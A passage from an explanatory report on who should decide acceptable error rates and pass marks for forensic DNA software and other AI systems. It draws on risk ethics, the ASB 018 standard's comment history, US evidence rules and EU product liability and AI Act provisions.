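Porter's division depends on someone deciding which expectations are reasonable, as does any law that judges a product by the safety the public may expect. A laboratory that thought it unreasonable to ask for a maximum error rate would move that complaint from the second row of the table to the third, and the remedy would change from rewriting the standard to educating jurors. What is reasonable can also change over time. The accountancy body ACCA thinks the gap has persisted partly because people expect more as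 auditors become able to do more. When a laboratory can run 3.69 million comparisons for one validation study, it is fair to ask for separate error rates for each type of mixture, even if nobody could have supplied them 20 years earlier.

### Leaving it to the people at risk

The formula for the total harm from DNA errors doesn't account for who suffers it. This is normal in professional risk analysis. As Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, analysts often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an unwanted event by how bad it would be. Two policies with the same total then count as equally good, even if one spreads the harm over everybody and the other concentrates it on a few people who gain nothing.

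Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes starting with the people instead. The analyst identifies who decides, who benefits and who is exposed to the risk, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. Applied to some of the systems already discussed, the first step looks like this:

| System | Who decides | Who benefits | Who bears the risk of errors |
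|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel scan | Hospital, with the patient's consent | Patient | Patient |
| DNA software | Laboratory | Police, prosecutors, victims, and suspects whom it clears | Innocent suspects whom it includes, and victims when it misses the culprit |
| Police facial search | Police forces | Police and victims | People in the database, and victims when it misses the culprit |
| Frontier AI model | Developer | Developer and its customers | Customers and the public |

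Someone who benefits from a risk that others bear has a reason to accept too much of it, however honest and competent they are. A police force that accepts more false matches gets more leads, while other people come under false suspicion. By contrast, a patient who accepts more false alarms in return for finding more cancers bears the harm as well as getting the benefit.

Hansson also argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to have others expose them to risk, meaning one that holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it. On this view, a laboratory has to justify the risk its pass mark poses to a defendant, rather than the defendant having to prove that the pass mark is too lenient.

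Business scholars reached a similar view of who matters. In 1984 the philosopher R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect an organisation's objectives or is affected by its pursuit of them. This definition makes defendants stakeholders in a forensic laboratory, but it includes so many other people that a manager could not give them all equal attention.

Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) theorised that managers pay most attention to people who have power over the organisation, a legitimate claim and an urgent need. The police and prosecutors who fund a laboratory's work often have all three. A defendant awaiting trial has a legitimate and urgent claim but little power. Mitchell and colleagues called such people "dependent" stakeholders because they need someone more powerful to take up their cause. The theory predicts what managers will do rather than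 what they should do. If it is right, a laboratory that can choose whom to consult will mostly hear from its customers.

AI auditors seem to value the views of those at risk more often than they document them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed people involved in AI auditing. Of 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 (41%) called it critical, but only two provided documents showing that they had involved any stakeholders. Secrecy explains some of this gap, as several auditors said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing documentation. Of 43 who were asked for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any.

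Consultation may also achieve little. One internal auditor at a social media company described workshops full of sticky notes that led to "maybe a couple of product tweaks" and never to changes in the model. But companies ignore auditors too. In the survey, 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that the companies did not make.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to make involvement routine in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their method includes interview questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the communities a system affects. They tried it on two systems, one of which helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. These interviews can reveal problems that a company's data would miss. However, the assessor then scores the system against best practices that the researchers wrote, so a housing applicant could describe a harm without having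 any say in how much of it was acceptable.

Giving people at risk a greater say raises the question of who would speak for them. Innocent suspects, people already in prison and future victims of crime all bear some risk from DNA software, but they want different things from it. Defence lawyers understand how the evidence can mislead, but they represent guilty clients as well as innocent ones. People whom a court has exonerated know what a false inclusion can do, but they are few and unelected. Asking the general public is no substitute, because Dong and colleagues found that people who had never claimed benefits misjudged what claimants would accept. A laboratory could ask each group separately and publish the differences, but it would still have to decide what to do about them.

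A right not to bear risks might also seem to give everyone a veto. If a system exposed 1,000 people to some risk and each had a 99% chance of agreeing to it, the chance of them all agreeing would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. No one could run a railway or a police force if everyone it put at risk had to agree.

Hansson answers that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them gains from being allowed to drive. Under this rule, each person loses the veto but is entitled to a reason that refers to their own advantage. It would not be enough to tell an innocent suspect that the software solves more crimes, but it might be enough to say that they are less likely to be wrongly accused than they were under the old method.

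### Negotiating a standard for the system's role

All of these proposals start from what a group of people wants or needs. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong starting point. Much AI research assumes that a system should satisfy the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. But a list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. People may also be unable to rank two things they value, and some of what they want may be unacceptable. For example, a user's thumbs-up for a flattering answer records a preference but doesn't show that the answer was good advice.

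Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. People already judge professionals this way. English courts require expert witnesses to put their duty to the court above their duty to whoever pays them. A prosecutor might prefer a witness who always helps the prosecution, but that preference is irrelevant to what makes a good expert witness. If DNA software has a similar role, the preferences of the laboratory's customers do not settle how it should perform.

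*A matter of principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) reaches the related conclusion that developers should align AI with principles that come from a fair process. Its conduct could then be justified to the people it affects, even to those whose claims lose out, because their claims would have been treated fairly. The paper criticises the idea that AI should simply follow its user's intentions, and the popular formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several people whose claims conflict, or explains why someone with different values should accept the result.

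Both papers are mainly about AI in general, and assistants in particular, so neither gives an error rate for a forensic laboratory. Their approach still has an advantage there, because negotiators can change how people use a system as well as how well it must perform. For example, defence lawyers might accept a higher false positive rate if prosecutors agreed never to bring a case on DNA evidence alone.

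Sceptics will say that the powerful usually win negotiations. A developer can send lawyers and statisticians to every meeting, while a former defendant may have to take a day off work to attend. The parties may also disagree about what they are negotiating for. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, observes that commercial developers are likely to see audits as a way to manage business risks, while public interest advocates want audits to help regulators prevent or remedy harm. Bogen recommends paying for meaningful participation and defining the acceptable range of results before a test. Payment would reduce the imbalance, but a former defendant would still have less influence than the police.

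Existing roles can be unfair as well. Several of the laboratories that validated STRmix belong to police organisations, and a police chief might say their role is to help detectives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that a role's standards need the agreement of everyone with a stake in it, so the police cannot define the role alone. That is a good reply if people have actually agreed. If the standards are only those that reasonable people would agree to, somebody has to say what those are, and philosophers and police chiefs may disagree about who is reasonable.

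Real negotiators can also settle on wording that commits nobody to anything. The announcement of ASB 018 described a process open to all stakeholders, and the resulting standard contains no maximum error rate. This doesn't prove that disagreement kept a limit out, but people who cannot agree on a limit will often agree to omit it. A fair process therefore needs a rule for what happens when the talks fail.

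### One DNA system, four verdicts

Suppose a laboratory tests its analysts and software together and finds a false positive rate of 0.2% and a false negative rate of 20%. Each year it compares 1,000 people, half of whom are contributors, with crime-scene samples. It can expect to wrongly include one person, find 400 contributors and miss 100. Everyone accepts these figures, but the laboratory has not published how the error rates vary with the amount of DNA in a sample.

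| Who decides | What they ask | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Informed users | Is it good enough for my purpose? | A detective looking for leads passes it. A defence expert with a very small sample cannot reach a verdict without more data. |
| Intended users of the audit report, here the laboratory, police and prosecutors | Does it meet the criteria we agreed, a maximum of 0.5% false positives and 25% false negatives? | Pass |
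| People at risk | Does it leave an innocent suspect better off? | It depends on what the laboratory would do without it. |
| Negotiators | Does it meet the standard for each role? | Pass for leads. Pass at trial only with conditions, such as other evidence against the defendant. |

The detective and the defence expert disagree because they have different purposes and different information. Publishing more data might reduce their disagreement, but it would not affect the second verdict, which depends on who chose the limits. If defence lawyers had been among the intended users and had insisted on a maximum of 0.1%, the same system would have failed.

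Whether the people at risk have good reason to accept the system depends on what the laboratory would do without it, which the error rates don't show. Suppose the laboratory's older method wrongly includes 1% of innocent suspects and the new system cuts that to 0.2%. Innocent suspects then have good reason to accept the system, even though it will still wrongly include someone. Now suppose that without the software the laboratory would reject these samples as too complex. An innocent suspect's risk of a false inclusion then rises from zero to 0.2%. Someone whom the police already strongly suspect might still welcome the test, because it will probably help to clear them, but someone picked from a long list with no other evidence has little to gain from it.

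It also matters how the police draw up the list. If they take most of their suspects from one neighbourhood, its residents bear most of the risk of false inclusions, while the whole city benefits from the crimes solved. The arrangement could then fail Hansson's requirement of a fair system, even with a false positive rate that would be acceptable elsewhere. The laboratory could not fix this by slightly improving the software, and an auditor who looked only at the software would miss it.

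Adding up the errors with the cost formula gives the most favourable verdict. The system finds 400 contributors for one false inclusion, so it is better than no test unless a false inclusion is more than 400 times as bad as a miss. Few people would say it is.

### Whose interests and whose judgement

Some of this disagreement disappears once people separate whose interests count from whose judgement counts. A doctor decides how much medicine to give a small child, but only the child's health should affect the decision. Similarly, a defendant's interest may be decisive even though a statistician sets the test. Butler and colleagues mostly discuss who is in a position to judge, and Hansson mostly discusses whose interests a decision has to respect, so a laboratory could follow both.

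Suppose everyone agrees that protecting innocent suspects matters most, and that the false positive rate must be below 0.1%. A statistician can then work out how large a test has to be, and a defendant can benefit from that work without understanding it. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent comparisons would be 0.999^n. That falls below 5% when n reaches about 3,000, so a laboratory that ran 3,000 comparisons without a false positive could be 95% confident of meeting the limit. The system with a rate of 0.2% would produce about six false positives in that test and would almost certainly fail.

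There are also good reasons not to let people judge matters in which they have a stake. Courts remove jurors who are related to the defendant. A guilty defendant would like software that never includes anybody, and a laboratory can protect innocent suspects without giving that wish any weight. The same principle counts against the laboratory, which has a stake in approving software it has already bought.

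But experts can't fully work out other people's interests from the outside. A statistician may count a false inclusion as harmless if prosecutors later drop the charge, while someone who has been through it knows that a person can lose their job over an arrest alone. A defence lawyer may know that clients often plead guilty before any expert has read the validation report, so errors a trial might have exposed go undiscovered. People with this kind of experience should help decide which errors to count in the test and how serious each one is, even if they leave the sample size to someone else.

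The choice of sample size also carries inductive risk. The laboratory would need about 3,000 comparisons for 95% confidence and about 4,600 for 99%, and innocent suspects have a stake in which confidence level the statistician chooses.

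## How standards bodies, courts and legislatures settle the conflict

Laboratories and judges can't wait for everyone to agree on who should choose an error limit or a confidence level, so they usually take an answer from an institution. Standards bodies write rules for testing, courts decide whether a jury may hear a result, and legislatures decide what the makers of a system owe to everyone else. All three listen to people whom a developer or laboratory could ignore, but they seldom name an error rate.

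### The comments on ASB 018

ASB 018 began as a draft by OSAC, a group of forensic science committees that NIST runs. OSAC's *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2016) lists the 12 members of the working group. Six came from forensic laboratories, three from universities, two from NIST and one from the drug company Merck. None came from a public defender's office or other defence organisation. The published standard has no such list, because the AAFS Standards Board decided to stop printing acknowledgements.

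The Board's DNA committee then revised the draft and voted on it. Anyone "materially interested and affected" can apply to join such a committee, including, in principle, a former defendant. Jin and colleagues note that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves the Board's standards, also requires a balance of interests and forbids any single interest from dominating.

Outsiders could send comments to the AAFS Standards Board, which answered more than 100 in a first round. Its *Re-Circulation* contains answers to 14 more on the revised text of November 2018. The Board dismissed the warning about "wholly inadequate" studies as "non-actionable" because the commenter gave no specifics. It required a proposed change with every comment, which is reasonable because a committee can't redraft a sentence in response to a general complaint, but the requirement favours people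 who already know how to write a standard.

Other commenters did give specifics:

| What commenters wanted | The drafters' answer | The published standard |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of test samples, or a rule for working one out | Partly accepted: no single number would suit every laboratory | "Sufficient studies", with no minimum |
| Source code for the defence | Rejected: outside the standard's scope | No access to code, but developers must publish their algorithms |
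| Comparison with other programs | Rejected: laboratories should not have to acquire several | No comparison required |
| Rules that also bind laboratories with older validations | Accepted with changes, then refused as a requirement | Laboratories "are advised" to review old validations |
| Tests with the wrong number of contributors | Accepted: "should" became "shall" | Studies "shall also consider" the effect |
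| A statement of how much repeated runs may differ | Accepted | Studies should show the range, but no limit applies |
| Developmental validation by someone independent of the developer and the laboratory | Accepted | No such requirement |

The drafters explained that a laboratory might test just a few four-person mixtures to decide not to accept them, while a laboratory that wants to interpret such mixtures needs to test many. That is a good reason not to set one number for every laboratory, but it doesn't answer the commenter's other suggestion, a rule for calculating how many samples are enough. Under such a rule, a laboratory that would tolerate a miss rate of at most 10% would need 29 independent comparisons without a miss to be 95% confident of meeting its limit, or 59 if its limit were 5%. The rule would suit laboratories of any size, but each would first have to state its limit.

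Several commenters wanted the defence to see the source code because an expert who has only the published equations can't tell whether the program implements them correctly. The drafters replied that a laboratory should not hand over a developer's proprietary code because doing so might break intellectual property law. They later added that nobody needs the code to complete an internal validation. Both replies concern laboratories, but ASB 018 also covers developmental validation, which the developer often carries out. The developer could show its own code to an expert under a confidentiality agreement.

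Some commenters asked for programs to be compared, saying that different ones had given "hugely discordant results" in real trials. The drafters objected to making laboratories acquire several programs, partly because of the cost. When a commenter in the second round pointed out that many are open source, the drafters answered that comparing methods is beyond the scope of any single validation. That may be true for a laboratory checking whether its own program works, but a defendant wants to know whether another respectable program would have called the same result inconclusive.

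OSAC's draft standard exempted software that a laboratory had already validated, which raised a question of fairness. One commenter objected that the reliability of the evidence against a defendant would then depend on when the laboratory acquired its software. The drafters removed the exemption and advised laboratories to review their earlier validations and supplement them where necessary. When a commenter asked them to make this mandatory, they replied only that they did not mean the standard to be retroactive and had used the same language in another standard.

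In two cases the drafters marked a comment as accepted but did not make the change. OSAC's draft described tests of repeated runs as the basis for setting "an acceptable amount of variation". A later draft dropped those words, and a commenter asked the drafters to restore them and explain what was acceptable. The standard published by the AAFS Standards Board calls only for the range of values. It also lets the developer carry out developmental validation alone, although a comment had asked for independent validation as well. OSAC's draft also required the people who design validation studies to understand likelihood ratios. The drafters weakened "shall" to "should", refused a request to change it back, and then published the standard without the sentence.

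Commenters won some useful changes. A laboratory that buys more sensitive equipment must now consider whether to revalidate its software. The drafters also deleted wording that would have let only official assessors see the documents showing compliance. These changes affect what laboratories test and record, but none sets a pass mark.

One commenter, who came close to asking for a pass mark, wanted laboratories to consider legal standards such as proof beyond reasonable doubt and to work out when a result is good enough for an investigation but not for a trial. The drafters answered that legal definitions were outside the scope of a scientific document. Jeffrey, who wanted scientists to leave such decisions to whoever acts on the result, might have agreed. But under ASB 018 the laboratory decides whether the software is good enough for casework, and the standard does not require it to consider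 what a court needs.

### Appeals, adoption and the revision

People who lose an argument in a standards committee can appeal. ANSI (2026) upheld an appeal by Andrew Sulner, a forensic document examiner, against another of the Board's standards, on training for document examiners, and the standard lost its national approval. One determined person can therefore stop a standard, but Sulner has a law degree and works in the field, and few defendants could do the same. A successful appeal also removes a standard without replacing it with a stricter one.

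An approved standard has only as much force as laboratories, accreditors and courts give it. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's entry on ASB 018, 11 state police laboratories adopted the standard in October 2023 but put off two provisions until May 2025. They openly recorded their adoption as partial. One of the delayed provisions, which is among the most useful to a defence expert, requires laboratories to keep their validation results so that third parties can examine them.

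The Board is now revising the standard. It announced the work in September 2025 (AAFS Standards Board, *ASB Newsletter*, 2025), and OSAC (2025) described the planned scope in its December bulletin. The new edition would cover validation and "the development and verification of the protocol for use in casework." This could matter a great deal, because a laboratory can use the casework protocol to refuse a type of sample on which the software did badly. In late November 2026 the Board still listed only the 2020 edition, and OSAC's list of documents open for comment did not include a draft revision.

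### A code that requires the criteria first

In England and Wales, a forensic laboratory is supposed to decide what counts as acceptable before it tests. The Forensic Science Regulator, a public official, writes a statutory code for forensic work. *Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code of Practice ('the Code') Validation Gap Analysis* (Kotecha, 2023) sets out the relevant clauses of the code's first version. Laboratories must show that a method is fit for purpose by validating it "against the end-user requirements", and the method must meet acceptance criteria.

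FCN's *Understanding Validation*, from a network that supports police forensic work, sets out the steps in order. The laboratory establishes what end users need, turns this into a specification, assesses the risks and sets acceptance criteria before it plans the tests, runs them and writes the report. Other FCN guidance gives the example of users who need to log on securely. The specification might turn this into a testable requirement for a unique username and password.

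For DNA software, the requirement might be that a court can rely on an inclusion from a three-person mixture. The specification would state the smallest amount of DNA the laboratory will accept and that the laboratory's own analysts will estimate the number of contributors. An acceptance criterion might be that at most 1 in 1,000 non-contributors scores above the reporting threshold. If the tests gave 2 in 1,000, the laboratory would contradict its own criterion by calling the result "as expected".

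The code also comes closer than ASB 018 to identifying whose needs count. In the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science providers validation*, the end user is mostly the criminal justice system, including the defence, at least in principle, rather than the analyst. But prosecutors and defence lawyers need different things from the same test, and a laboratory that writes "the criminal justice system requires reliable results" has not said whose needs the test must meet. Requiring a criterion also doesn't ensure that it is strict. Police forces can use shared validation materials from FCN, which saves work but could spread a lenient criterion as easily as a strict one.

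More people outside forensic science have a say in the code than in ASB 018. The law requires the Regulator to consult before changing the code, though only "such persons as the Regulator considers appropriate", according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of practice consultation response report* (2025). A minister then has to approve the change and put it before Parliament. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* (2025) went through this process in March 2025 and was due to replace the first version on 2 October 2025, according to the *Technical Bulletin* (2025) from UKAS, the national accreditation body. Ministers and members of Parliament answer to voters, including people the police might wrongly accuse, but they are unlikely to debate the error rate for a DNA mixture from five people.

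### What judges do with a laboratory's tests

Courts hear from defendants, whom standards bodies seldom consult. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers expert evidence must show that the evidence is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied. The defence can call its own expert and cross-examine the analyst.

The "more likely than not" standard sets how sure a judge must be that a method is reliable, not how often a reliable method may be wrong. Two judges could both be 60% sure that software meets their idea of reliability, even if one would allow ten times as many false positives as the other.

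Judges have used limits set by laboratories to decide which DNA results to admit. According to Jin and colleagues, one goal of internal validation is to establish an operational range, the kinds of sample for which a laboratory has demonstrated acceptable performance. Courts excluded DNA results on the basis of that range in *U.S. v. Ortiz* (2024) and *U.S. v. Johnston* (2025). In *U.S. v. Lewis* (2020), the court considered a similar question and admitted only some of the evidence.

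These rulings protected defendants from results that the laboratories' own tests didn't support, and they show that validation can affect a case. But a judge has to be careful about what "range" means. Suppose one laboratory tests its software on 40 five-person mixtures and wrongly includes 5% of non-contributors, while another tests no five-person mixtures at all. If the judge asks only whether the laboratory tested this kind of sample, the judge will exclude the second laboratory's evidence but admit the first's, even though the first laboratory's test results were a reason to exclude it.

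The definition of an operational range should prevent this, because it refers to acceptable performance, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. The STRmix reports that Jin and colleagues studied set no limits on use. A judge who does not want to rely on the laboratory's opinion can ask for the error rates on samples like the one in the case, and ask why those rates are good enough for a trial.

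Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert*, one factor federal judges consider when assessing an expert's method is whether standards control how people use it. The court in *U.S. v. Anderson* (2023) applied *Daubert* and counted compliance with standards from SWGDAM and the AAFS Standards Board in favour of admission.

Because ASB 018 lets the laboratory set the pass mark, a court that takes compliance as evidence of reliability may be accepting the laboratory's own judgment of its work. Jin and colleagues quote an earlier warning that courts could mistake conformity to a "vacuous standard" for scientific validity. It is still reasonable for judges to consult a standard, since most aren't statisticians and compliance is only one factor.

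Courts also rule only on the cases that reach them, so a defendant who pleads guilty never gets a ruling on the software.

### A proposed rule for machine evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, so it already covers a DNA analyst who relies on software. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. The committee, which advises the federal judiciary, proposed Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output offered this way.

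The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the proposal in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Its *Hearing Schedule* (2026) lists a law professor, the ACLU, lawyers from large firms and an association of trial lawyers. The Department of Justice and the federal public defenders both have votes on the committee, so the defence has a formal place in rule-making that it lacked in the working group for ASB 018.

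Commenters disagreed about whether courts need a rule at all. Some told the committee to wait because no problem had yet arisen, while the ACLU and others replied that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term.

They also disagreed about whether a party should always have to provide an expert. Some thought a party could prove a system's reliability in other ways, such as through "unbiased validation tests", so a validation report could take the expert's place. The defence would then lose the chance to cross-examine an expert about what error rate they would consider too high.

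The committee's redraft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, with reasonable notice to the other side. The redraft contains no error rate. It would change little for DNA software, because an analyst usually testifies already.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. The judiciary's Standing Committee agreed in June and sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary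 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### What the public is entitled to expect

A legislature can let injured people sue regardless of what the developer promised or the customer agreed to. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm, even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, the first test depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not on what a particular person expected. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

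After someone has suffered harm, a judge decides what the public is entitled to expect of the product. The judge considers how the company presented it, how people could foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. If the product is meant to prevent damage, the judge also considers any failure to do so. The EU's Court of Justice applied the older version of this test to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in 2015. It ruled that a device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with a potential defect, even if nobody had shown that that particular device was faulty. It reasoned that patients who depend on such devices are entitled to expect especially high safety.

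Suppose a European hospital buys software that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, as Epic's did in Michigan. A patient who gets antibiotics too late could argue that the public is entitled to expect more from a product meant to warn doctors. The manufacturer could reply that doctors should not rely on the alert alone, and that catching a third of cases is better than catching none. A contract in which the hospital accepted the miss rate would not defeat the claim. To help the patient prove the case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the patient has shown to be likely.

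This test gives weight to people whom the other institutions often overlook, but it covers only some of the harms AI systems cause. The directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool would need to rely on another law, as would someone questioned by police after a false facial match. Developers also have to guess how a judge will apply the test, and the first clear answer may come years after people begin using the product.

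### Who judges residual risk

The EU's AI Act is meant to work before anyone suffers harm. The developer of a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, will have to reduce its risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who judges this, but for most high-risk systems the developer assesses its own compliance and so makes the first judgement. Public authorities can challenge that judgement later.

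The Act requires developers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A developer could not choose the pass mark for a hiring tool after seeing its test results. This requirement is stronger than anything in ASB 018, but the developer can still choose a lenient threshold, as it can under the US state laws on frontier AI.

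Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino examined an earlier draft of the Act in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They argued that the European Commission's requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable, since a developer can almost always do a little more at some cost. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which required a reasonable judgement and let developers weigh costs against benefits, as courts do in negligence cases. They thought it would also make clear that deciding what risk is acceptable involves values. Because a developer that weighs costs and benefits in private may count its own costs more carefully than other people's, they wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a meaningful say.

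The final Act requires risk reduction as far as technically feasible, and it omits the Parliament's word "reasonably" from the sentence on acceptable risk. It therefore gives little help to a developer who can make a system safer only by making it much less useful.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024) that the Act treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, although these are separate matters. An expert might accept a benefit system's error rate while claimants still distrust the agency that runs it, perhaps because it has treated them badly before. Their distrust concerns what the agency will do when the system gets something wrong, so it does not depend on a mistake about the error rate.

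Developers will be able to show compliance with much of the Act by following European technical standards. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), by the same three researchers, considers how standards bodies might handle questions such as what fairness requires. If these bodies answer such questions themselves, technical experts make political choices without a democratic mandate, but if they include only what everybody already agrees on, they leave the hard questions to developers. The history of ASB 018 fits the second case quite well, since its drafters agreed on which properties to test but not on how good the results should be.

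The researchers recommend standards that specify minimum tests and require developers to publish the results, so that people closer to each use can decide what is acceptable. This would help the defence experts who can't find detailed validation data. New York City's hiring law shows how this approach could fail, because applicants can't use results that employers don't publish, and even well-informed applicants may have no power to reject the tool.

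### Letting the other side run the test

If the defence can test the software, a defendant doesn't have to wait for an institution to set a better standard. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Rediet Abebe and colleagues, 2022) proposes robust adversarial testing, in which the defence identifies the conditions relevant to the case and looks for those under which the software performs worst. Ordinary validation tends to report averages over many kinds of sample, but a defendant needs to know how the software performs on samples like the one in the case.

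Suppose a program wrongly includes 0.2% of non-contributors overall. The sample in the case is a three-person mixture with very little DNA, and the defence says the defendant's cousin left it. The defence expert tests similar mixtures containing DNA from relatives and finds a false positive rate of 5%. Even if the program passes a general limit of 0.5%, the judge could still have good reason to exclude this result.

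A prosecutor might fairly object that anyone who searches long enough will find a bad result. If a program has a true error rate of 2% under all conditions, and a defence expert tests it under 20 conditions with 50 independent comparisons each, there is about a 30% chance that at least one condition will show an error rate of 8% or more by luck alone. The defence can answer this objection, and meet the same demand it makes of the laboratories, by naming the conditions before the test or by repeating the worst one with new samples.

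The defence also needs access to the program, and courts have sometimes been more willing than the drafters of ASB 018 to provide it. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence in *State v. Pickett* be given access to TrueAllele's source code, with protection for the developer's trade secrets. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let the defence examine the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, which the city's laboratory had written and used before STRmix. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, who later co-wrote the study of STRmix audits, found that the program left some data out of its calculations in a way that users might not notice. The laboratory defended the program's results, but the courts had not learned of this behaviour from the laboratory's own validation.

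This is good evidence that an opponent can find things a friendly audit doesn't report, but weaker evidence about how often such discoveries would change a verdict. Such a challenge takes money, an expert and a judge willing to order disclosure, so most defendants will never mount one. Defence offices could spread the cost over many cases by sharing a laboratory or a set of test samples.

### Bringing affected people in earlier

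Jin and colleagues recommend that people other than a standard's intended users help to design it. Laboratories want flexibility because they must carry out the tests, so the committee also needs someone with a reason to argue for stricter rules. Inviting comments doesn't give outsiders the same influence. By the time commenters saw ASB 018, its drafters had settled its purpose and could reject proposals as out of scope. A public defender who had helped to write the scope could have argued that it should include access to source code.

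Some evidence suggests that this kind of involvement changes how a system behaves. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that matches food donations to organisations that need them. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should weigh need against travel distance. Each model's preference then counted as a vote on where a donation should go. The researchers found that the resulting system distributed food more fairly and that participants considered the process fairer.

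A food charity is an easier case than a criminal court. Its donors and recipients broadly want the same thing, unlike a prosecutor and a defendant, and mistakes in allocating donations don't send anyone to prison. The study also concerned the design of a system rather than a standard for auditing one. Still, it shows that people without technical training can express a trade-off precisely enough for software to follow it, so their lack of expertise is a poor reason to leave them out.

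The revision of ASB 018 would be a good opportunity to try this. Before circulating a draft, the AAFS Standards Board could show laboratory managers, prosecutors, defenders and exonerated people the same error rates and ask each group which it would accept at trial and why. The groups would probably disagree. If the Board published their answers with the standard, a laboratory choosing its own pass mark would at least have to explain whose answer it had followed.
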